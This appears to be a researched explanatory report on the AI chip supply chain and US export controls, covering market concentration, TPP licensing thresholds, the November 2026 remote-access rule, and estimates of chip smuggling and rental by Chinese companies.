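Akimitsu compares the steps using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which antitrust officials use to measure market concentration. The index adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares, so a market with one supplier scores 10,000 and a market with two equal suppliers scores 5,000. US officials consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. EUV lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100, HBM 4,174 and design software 2,030. Cloud computing scores only 1,410, and the use of frontier models about 1,150.

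The index measures how a market is divided among its present suppliers, not how much customers depend on them. Based on Counterpoint's newer market shares, HBM would score about 3,900, down from about 4,800 a year earlier, but a customer refused by all three suppliers would be no better off. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) cites a related OECD warning that overall market shares can understate dependence on an input with no good substitute.

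A high score can also exaggerate a supplier's power. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, so its score is even higher than TSMC's in packaging. But gallium is a byproduct of aluminum refining, and other countries produced it until a few years ago and could do so again if they were willing to pay for the plants. China could cause serious trouble in the meantime, but its dominance would probably last years rather than decades.

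Akimitsu also distinguishes the danger of an input becoming expensive from the danger of losing it altogether. A price increase raises a product's total cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. The gallium in a chip costs so little that even a large price increase barely matters, but a factory without any gallium cannot make the chips that need it. HBM made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading accelerators at the end of 2025, so its makers can hurt customers by raising prices as well as by refusing to sell.

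The table below gives the number of suppliers outside China for each step. The replacement times are rough estimates for a well-funded newcomer that can still buy what it needs from the other steps. For comparison, ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began large-scale production with EUV machines only around 2019. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometer chips, planned to start mass production in 2027, and it had government money, IBM technology and access to ASML's machines.

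| Step | Capable suppliers | Largest share | Main governments with authority | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | 3 | Top three, 74% (2025) | United States | 5–10 years |
| Accelerator design | 4 at large scale | Nvidia, about 86% (2025) | United States | 3–5 years |
| EUV machines | 1 | ASML, 100% | Netherlands, United States | 10–20 years |
| Advanced fabrication | 3 | TSMC, about 90% (2025) | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | 5–10 years |
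| HBM | 3 | SK Hynix, 50% (mid-2026) | South Korea, United States | 4–7 years |
| Advanced packaging | About 5 | TSMC, about 90% (2025) | Taiwan | 2–4 years |
| Server assembly | Dozens | No dominant firm | Many | Under 1 year |
| Data centers | Dozens | Top five owners, 71% (2025) | Country where the site is | 1–5 years, depending on power |

By these estimates, EUV lithography is the strongest chokepoint, followed by fabrication and HBM. Packaging is more concentrated than HBM but easier to replace. Replacement would take longer for a country that lost access to several steps at once, because it could not build an advanced factory until it had its own EUV machines. China is in roughly this position and is working on most of the steps at the same time. The countries that control the steps also depend on one another. American chip designers rely on factories in Asia, which rely on foreign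 machines and materials.

### Rivals to Nvidia

Nvidia's position looks easier to challenge than ASML's or TSMC's. Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom, and Amazon develops its Trainium chips with help from firms such as Marvell and Alchip. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own chips. The 86% figure for Nvidia probably measures sales, so it would leave out most of the chips Google builds for itself.

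Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share of the world's HBM consumption rose from roughly 45% to over 75% between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025, partly because each new Nvidia chip carried more memory. Nvidia was still the largest buyer in 2026, although Google's demand was growing fastest, according to TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026).

Google's and Amazon's chips also depend on most of the same suppliers. TSMC makes and packages their logic chips, and the same three companies supply the memory. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that orders for AI chips filled the production lines TSMC uses for current accelerators, whoever had designed them. A customer who switches from Nvidia to Google may pay less and wait less, but remains just as exposed to an earthquake or a war in Taiwan. The switch makes little difference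 to the US government's power, since both designers are American.

A successful challenge to TSMC would change more, because it would give another government direct authority over a step that now takes place mostly in Taiwan. The US government would gain that authority if Intel won large orders for accelerators, and South Korea's would if Samsung did.

### The comparison with nuclear goods

Supporters of chip controls often point out that even nuclear technology has a less concentrated supply chain. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of 48 countries that coordinate their export controls, keeps a list of "dual-use" goods, such as certain pumps and strong metals, that have both ordinary and nuclear uses. Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips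 have only one. The range comes from a 2019 study and had already appeared in the paper by Sastry and colleagues, which Belfield co-wrote.

Controls on chips need the cooperation of fewer companies and governments than controls on nuclear goods do. For chips, Belfield lists the United States and four of its allies or partners: Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Controlled nuclear goods also have commercial producers in countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), as King's College London's *Commercial producers of NSG controlled dual-use goods* (2016) documents. Having so few companies in the chip supply chain also makes secret production harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, argues that outsiders could monitor the chain fairly easily and that a country would struggle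 to copy it unnoticed, though it acknowledges that China already has an emerging chain of its own.

But the nuclear list covers individual goods, while the figures for chips usually refer to whole steps. Five companies supply 90% of silicon wafers, and several sell the special chemicals and gases that factories need, so a list of individual chipmaking goods would look more like the nuclear one. It would still include EUV machines, which only one company makes.

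Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, even though dozens of companies make some of the controlled goods, so the number of manufacturers doesn't explain how well nuclear controls have worked either. International inspections have helped, and most countries have promised by treaty not to build such weapons. AI has no comparable treaty. Inspectors can also detect radiation from nuclear material at a border, but chips, as Sastry and colleagues note, give off none. Few buyers have a legitimate use for equipment that enriches uranium, whereas private companies buy accelerators by the million.

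Belfield points out that chips are in one respect easier to control than highly enriched uranium, which remains usable in a weapon for decades. New generations of chips arrive so quickly that a country cannot build up a lasting stockpile and has to keep buying to stay at the frontier.

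## How does export law turn the supply chain into control over who gets chips?

Nvidia can design a chip in California, have TSMC make it in Taiwan and sell it to a data center in Malaysia without the chip entering the United States. The US government can still block the sale. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can list sensitive goods and forbid trade in them without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, writes the detailed rules.

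Those rules apply to exports from the United States and to "reexports" from one foreign country to another. They also apply to "in-country transfers", meaning any change within a foreign country in who uses a listed item or what they use it for.

### The list and the TPP formula

The Commerce Control List describes goods by their technical properties, not by brand. AI accelerators come under entry 3A090, and servers containing them under 4A090. Whether a chip belongs there depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP):

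TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers. A chip can usually handle twice as many 8-bit numbers a second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives about the same score for both. If the scores differ, the highest one counts.

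Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros. The export rules exclude this shortcut, which halves the figure to about 989.5. Nvidia already counts each step as two operations, so the only remaining calculation is to multiply by the bit length, 16, which gives about 15,800.

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the strictest category. That limit is just low enough to include the A100, the H100's predecessor, which scores 4,992. It also includes a gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, which scores about 5,300, so controls on AI chips affect some ordinary computing, though not much.

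A manufacturer could try to avoid the limit by dividing one powerful chip into several small ones. BIS therefore also looks at performance density, the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 still falls into the strictest category if its density is at least 5.92.

TPP leaves out memory speed, which matters especially for inference, the work of answering users' questions. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has a TPP below 2,400 but faster memory than the H100, so it is good for inference even though it is poor for training.

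### When a seller needs a license

A chip on the list can still be exported, but the seller has to find out whether the sale needs a license. That depends on the destination, the end user and where the end user is headquartered.

The main destinations of concern are the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), including China. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. Sales of advanced chips to two other groups, which include much of the Middle East and Central Asia, also need a license.

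The end-user test applies to particular organizations wherever they are. BIS publishes an Entity List of companies and institutions that need a license even for goods others can buy freely. The Chinese company Huawei has been on it since 2019. A listed company could get around this by buying through a subsidiary with another name, and in September 2025 BIS extended the controls to companies at least half owned by listed ones. According to the Federal Register (2025), it suspended this rule for a year from November 10, following a trade truce with China.

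The headquarters test is broader because it doesn't rely on a list of names. Since November 17, 2023, any company that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is, has needed a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world. A Chinese cloud company therefore can't avoid the controls by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore.

BIS reviews license applications together with other departments. They review some under a "presumption of denial", meaning the applicant will almost certainly fail, and decide others case by case. A seller who knowingly ships without a license can go to prison for up to 20 years. "Knowledge" in these rules includes awareness that something is very probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by avoiding questions about a suspicious buyer.

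### Chips made abroad

An ordinary export control would miss most AI chips because they ship from Taiwan. The US has two ways to reach them. The older one covers foreign products that contain more than a "de minimis" share of controlled American parts, usually 25% by value.

The foreign direct product rule applies US law even to a product with no American parts, if the maker used certain American technology or software, or made it in a plant whose essential equipment is a product of American technology. Every company that makes advanced chips uses machines from American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and most chip designers use American software. So in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip made outside China.

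The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959, but few people outside the export business had heard of it until 2020, when the US used it to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips. BIS added a version for AI chips and supercomputers in 2022. In December 2024, it added controls on high-bandwidth memory and foreign direct product rules for equipment that would help China make advanced chips. The memory controls mattered most to South Korea's memory makers. The equipment rules exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which control such exports themselves.

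American officials can punish a Taiwanese chipmaker for breaking this law by cutting it off from American machines, spare parts, software and repairs, even though they cannot arrest a manager at its factory. The law works because of these chokepoints in chipmaking, since an advanced factory could not run for long without them. It has much less force against a Chinese factory that already cannot get new American equipment, because the US has little left to take away.

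### From October 2022 to May 2026

On October 7, 2022, BIS introduced its first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China. The controls covered chips that exceeded two limits, one on processing power (equivalent to a TPP of 4,800) and one on the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower links and nearly the same processing power. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed limit, which brought both chips under control. It also added performance density and the headquarters test, and extended the license requirement to more countries.

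In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Until then, most countries could buy advanced chips without a license. The new rule required a license for nearly the whole world, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. Most other countries would each face a standard cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule, published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also controlled model weights for the first time, covering models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations whose developers keep the weights private.

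Companies generally had to comply with the Diffusion Rule by May 15, 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Chip companies and several allied governments had objected to the rule's caps. The replacement took a year and a half, during which the Diffusion Rule formally remained in place and exporters had to guess which parts still applied.

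The US then loosened its policy toward China. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, with a 25% payment going to the US government, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same total processing performance (TPP), which is more than three times the limit set in 2022.

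On January 15, 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covers chips already on sale in the United States with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule mentions by name, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit existing products. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits.

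To qualify, the seller has to show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders and that the sale will not take up factory capacity they need. It can ship to China at most half as many units of a product, such as Nvidia's H200, as it ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers, and the application must name any remote users from China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Fenwick's *BIS opens door* adds that neither the buyer nor those who rent the chips can pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone BIS doesn't know about.

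An independent American laboratory must also test the chips in the United States before they leave. It can test a sample from each batch, so testing is more likely to catch a mislabeled model than a few altered chips. Direct shipments from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial, so the chips have to pass through the US first. The government can then collect its 25% through a tariff that took effect on the same day.

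Under the January rule, a Beijing company could now apply for H200s for a data center in China with some hope of success, but an application for the same chips for its subsidiary in Malaysia faced a presumption of denial. Some exporters were unsure whether the subsidiary needed a license at all. The Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips to a different part of the regulations, and BIS had then announced that it would not enforce the new requirements in that part.

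On May 31, 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the headquarters test still applied because it predated the Diffusion Rule. But BIS let data centers that had already received chips without a license keep using and servicing them "until further notice", according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026).

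### The November 2026 rule on remote access

None of these rules stopped a Chinese company from renting chips. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that a company providing computing power over a network is not exporting anything. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that data centers could therefore legally rent chips to customers in countries where they could not have shipped them. For someone training a model, renting is nearly as good as owning, because the customer can send its data and code to the data center and get back the finished weights.

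*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) closed much of this gap. It is an interim final rule, meaning that it applies before the agency takes comments. It took effect on November 19, 2026, with comments open until January 19, 2027. In its announcement, BIS (2026) attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and said the rule was meant to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on shipments.

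The rule still regulates the chips rather than their rental. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. Officials review applications case by case. The rule also reaches chips that are already abroad, because renting them to a Chinese-owned company for the first time changes their use, which counts as an in-country transfer. The data center may then need a license even though the chips haven't moved.

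"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H100s or roughly 200 of Nvidia's newer B300s. The limit is low for training. At the 30% efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume, 760 H100s would need about 70 years for a training run as large as Grok 4's. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, or about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the limit. But the limit still allows a few hundred H100s, which are enough to adapt an existing model or to run one for many customers.

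The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers" to prevent a data center company from staying under the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), these are sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system. Most large cloud companies connect their sites in similar ways, so Morrison Foerster advises them to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese-owned customers. A customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected companies. Training one large model on them would be difficult because the sites would have to exchange data constantly, but the customer could easily use them for separate jobs.

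The rule has no de minimis exception, so a company cannot avoid it by building the chips into a foreign-made server. This particular rule does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold on its own.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, including those of online shops and social media companies, because BIS does not consider them a comparable threat to national security. ByteDance could rent thousands of accelerators in Malaysia to choose videos for TikTok users, but would be over the limit if it used the same machines to train a language model. The US government could have used chip controls against a foreign social media company here, but decided not to. The exemption also makes the rule harder to apply, since a data center operator has to know what its customer's programs do as well as who owns the customer.

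Data centers that were already renting out more than the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so they could lose access to new chips. This may threaten a cloud company more than a fine would, because its customers want the latest chips every year. Morrison Foerster points out that the rule also makes contestable claims about whether some past rentals were legal, so a company could be in legal trouble even if it stops in time.

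A separate part of the rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where advanced chips need a license, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent do not need this license if the exporter files reports. The government can add more countries, and it threatens those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a worse export status.

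Singapore and Malaysia have responded cautiously. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's government was studying the details and that the rule could end Southeast Asia's data center boom. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021. It told the industry to obey the rule, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

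The rule also makes it harder to order AI chips from a factory under false pretenses. A factory sees a chip's design but may not know how the customer will use it. Since January 2025, chip factories and packaging companies have had to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips. BIS (2026) lists three ways to overcome this presumption, which involve an approved designer, an approved packaging company, or a designer that meets criteria for authorization. The November rule gives designers in countries where AI chips need a license fewer of these options.

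The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. The US therefore controls who can buy the chips and, above a certain amount, who can rent them, but it no longer has a specific export control on the models trained on them. License conditions can still cover the weights, as they do for H200s in China.

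The new control applies to data centers "wherever located" if the customer or its parent is headquartered in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Iran. Some news reports misstate this. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, says the data centers themselves are in embargoed countries, but chips sent to those countries already needed a license.

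### A Malaysian data center, before and after

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company runs a data center in the state of Johor with 4,000 H100s. It rents 1,000 of them to a Singapore company whose parent is in Beijing, and it has no other Chinese-owned customers.

Before November 19, 2026, the Malaysian company could buy the H100s without a license. US law applied to the chips through the foreign direct product rule, even though TSMC had made them in Taiwan. But BIS was not enforcing the license requirement for Malaysia, and the company was headquartered there and was not on any list. It could also rent the chips out freely because BIS did not count remote access as an export. If the Singapore company had tried to buy the same 1,000 chips, it would have needed a license and almost certainly would not have received one.

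The rental is now over the limit, because a thousand H100s have a combined TPP of 15.8 million. The data center must get a license by February 17 or risk its future supply. Alternatively, it could reduce the rental to about 750 chips or find customers from other countries for all 1,000. If it wants to buy more H100s, the seller will need a license because the chips are going to Malaysia, even if no Chinese-owned company will ever use them.

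The table compares this data center with some variations. It assumes that each rental is the data center's only one to a Chinese-owned company.

| Transaction in Malaysia | License needed before? | License needed now? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned data center buys H100s | Not in practice | Yes |
| American-owned data center buys H100s for non-Chinese customers | Not in practice | No, but the exporter must report |
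| Chinese-owned company buys H100s | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese-owned company rents 1,000 H100s to train a model | No | Yes |
| Chinese-owned company rents 700 H100s | No | No |
| Chinese-owned company rents 1,000 H100s to recommend videos | No | No |

An American-owned data center in Malaysia would also need a license for the 1,000-chip rental, because its exemption covers only the license requirement based on destination.

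The rule covers shipments to overseas data centers and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not apply to chips that stay in the United States. A Chinese-owned company that loses its H100s in Johor could therefore look for replacements in a Texas data center, unless some other restriction applies to it.

The Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would address this more directly. It would amend the 2018 export control law so that BIS could regulate a foreign person's use of controlled chips over a network in the same way as a shipment. BIS could then require a license for the rental itself, wherever the chips were, without showing that someone had exported or transferred them. The bill would also make the controls harder to challenge in court. The 2018 law refers to exports, reexports and transfers of items, and a company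 challenging the November rule could argue that renting out computing time is none of these.

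## What have the chip controls achieved, and how many chips got past them?

Export controls can keep Nvidia's best chips out of China and still fail to hold back Chinese AI, because developers there can use Chinese chips or rent foreign ones abroad. They may also get more out of each chip than their American rivals do. It therefore helps to distinguish how many chips the controls denied to China, how much total compute Chinese developers have, and how good their models are. The controls have probably reduced legal chip sales a lot and total compute by less. Nobody has managed to measure their effect on the models.

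### Chips that China could not buy

Nvidia's earlier business gives a rough idea of how many chip sales the controls prevented. The company told investors in November 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had been bringing in 20–25% of its data center revenue. Researchers compare chips of different strengths by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do as many 8-bit operations a second. The leading chip designers have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and Nvidia made roughly 60% of them, so a fifth of Nvidia's output would be 2.4 million. The analyst Aqib Zakaria, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, puts China's legal purchases of foreign chips at about 460,000. The controls may therefore have kept around two million H100-equivalents from Chinese buyers. The true figure could be much lower, since Chinese companies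 might not have expanded as fast as American ones even with free access to chips.

How much computing power Chinese companies could buy depended on the details of the rules. After the first controls in October 2022, they bought nearly 240,000 of Nvidia's A800s and H800s, until the October 2023 rule stopped those sales. Nvidia then switched to the much weaker H20. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which equal 224,000 H100s in raw computing power, but more than that for inference. In April 2025 the US restricted the H20 too, and Nvidia expected a charge of $5.5 billion. The US lifted that restriction in July, but Beijing then limited H20 imports, so the American controls are no longer the only reason Chinese companies have fewer chips.

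Sales of the H200 could reverse much of this. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so that would be about twice the computing power China had previously bought legally from foreign companies. The first orders were still unconfirmed when ChinaTalk made its count.

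### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5% to about 14%, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest figure, just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland Chinese customers bought, and leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

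Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, gives another estimate, which uses customs records and Chinese production to measure where chips end up. By this estimate, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The estimate may include some smuggled chips, because a server that left another country in breach of American law can still pass openly through Chinese customs.

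The American lead in AI compute seems to be growing. The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026). It received 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI data reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% of the compute, so the average chip there has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. The controls are an obvious cause of that difference, since they apply to the most powerful chips. They explain less of the overall American lead, because American companies have also spent far more on data centers.

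ChinaTalk's total is higher because it includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

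The total of about 2.8 million is about 14% of the world's 20 million. Nick Corvino, another ChinaTalk writer, also arrived at about 2.8 million by working backward from the compute that China's models would need for training and use. Zakaria is confident in the number only to within a factor of ten.

### Estimates of smuggling

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an early detailed estimate of chip smuggling. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The researchers modeled smuggling through small shell companies and through real cloud companies that buy many chips and pass some of them on. They set plausible ranges for the number of such companies and the size of their orders, partly from press reports,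 then drew random values from those ranges many times to produce a spread of possible totals.

CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stock claims implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate, and several may be offering the same chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. First, it added up public allegations, which came to about 280,000 H100-equivalents, then reduced the total for allegations that might be false or exaggerated and increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of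 chips each might sell in a year, which gave a median of 700,000.

The export-end estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of it, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody knows the rate for chips. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up nearly 90% of the documented total, and no court had decided either when Epoch AI published.

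ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 lies within Epoch AI's range, but the two estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 number from CNAS, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its model of Chinese dealers from CNAS too. A single new case can also change an estimate considerably. ChinaTalk's 2025 median rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

Even the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips, 290,000 H100-equivalents, would be enough to train a model as large as Grok 4 in a few months if one developer had them all in one place. But the chips are spread among many buyers, and Nvidia does not repair them.

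### Prosecutions

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged several people who worked for Supermicro, an American server maker, over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips. They allege that the defendants sold the servers to a front company, which sent most of them on to China. They allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. For the rest, they argue that the front company could not have stored or used so many machines. Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth were diverted.

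The Supermicro case is part of a larger enforcement effort. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations into semiconductor smuggling. Defendants have admitted to much smaller quantities than those in the Supermicro case. For example, a plea deal in a case involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s.

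Prosecutors charged the Supermicro defendants about ten months after the shipments of April and May 2025, too late to get the chips back. Charges may still deter others, and Epoch AI thinks the disruption of several large operations may have reduced smuggling. But CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit on three deals reported in the press, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all export controls.

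Many of the chips that get past the controls seem to pass through Malaysia, which has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the country intercepted servers worth that amount, which the shippers had declared as electrical components. The shipment probably contained only about 30 servers.

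### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. According to C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, it is reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS also reports that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

Megaspeed is under suspicion because it had imported at least 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centers. Epoch AI includes the other 50,000 in its list of alleged diversions, though its model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. Some could have been in storage or in transit.

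The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. As of November 11, 2026, no charges had been reported against Megaspeed or Nvidia (EconoTimes, *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request*, 2026). Megaspeed denies that its chips reached China, and Singapore has been conducting its own inquiry (Croucher, *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, 2026).

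Even if every missing chip is found, Chinese customers could rent the 86,000 that Nvidia did locate. Renting them was generally legal until the November rule.

### SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts

The highest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry. Its *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million of them. If the chips were all B200s, which do more computation per watt, they would have the computing power of nearly two million H100s.

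The figure draws on private sources, but Nanos and colleagues also make a case from public trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan records going to China. They acknowledge that part of the gap arises because Taiwan lists the country it ships to, while China lists the country where the goods were made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia and China counts it as an import from Taiwan. The gap therefore shows that servers reach China indirectly, but not that they contain AI chips, because the customs category also covers ordinary servers, which anyone can sell to China without a license.

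Nanos and colleagues use prices to infer what the servers contain. Servers traded through Malaysia and Indonesia are worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average. This average is higher than that for servers going to the United States, and it rose sharply in 2026. A server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips costs roughly that much, while an ordinary server costs a small fraction of it. The memory shortage also made ordinary servers more expensive in 2026, but it could hardly have raised their average price to $400,000. Many of these servers therefore likely contain AI chips.

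The public statistics still account for much less than 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 for eight chips, that would buy about 220,000 chips, which need roughly 0.4 gigawatts. The rest would have to come from earlier years or other routes, such as reexports from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe are the largest source. Outsiders cannot check the private data, and SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells the databases behind it.

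A narrower comparison is also consistent with smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Different record-keeping could explain part of this gap too, for example if Malaysian-made servers traveled through Hong Kong.

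| Estimate | Period | Amount smuggled | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Nanos and colleagues | Through late 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts, or roughly 1–2 million H100-equivalents | None given |

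### Renting abroad, and the first effects of the November rule

Researchers have found signs that Chinese developers used Blackwell chips for their models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). This does not prove smuggling, because the chips could have been in another country. In 2025, for example, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data and used it to build models on Nvidia chips in local data centers. They planned to take the finished models home, Fortune (2025) reported.

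ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies get more compute from renting than from any other source, but the estimate is very uncertain. It depends most on the size of a cluster in Johor that Oracle provides to ByteDance. ChinaTalk also asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their compute served Chinese firms, and none gave a figure. Chinese developers can probably use rented chips for large training runs even from another continent, because the fast links needed during training are between the chips themselves. Zakaria doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances.

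The November 2026 rule threatens this supply, and companies reacted well before its February deadline. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries where such shipments now need a license. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly looking for buyers for their chips, and banks have paused lending to such projects.

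These reports cover only the first few weeks, and it is not yet clear how much compute Chinese developers will lose. Some data centers may get licenses, and Chinese companies can still rent chips in the United States.

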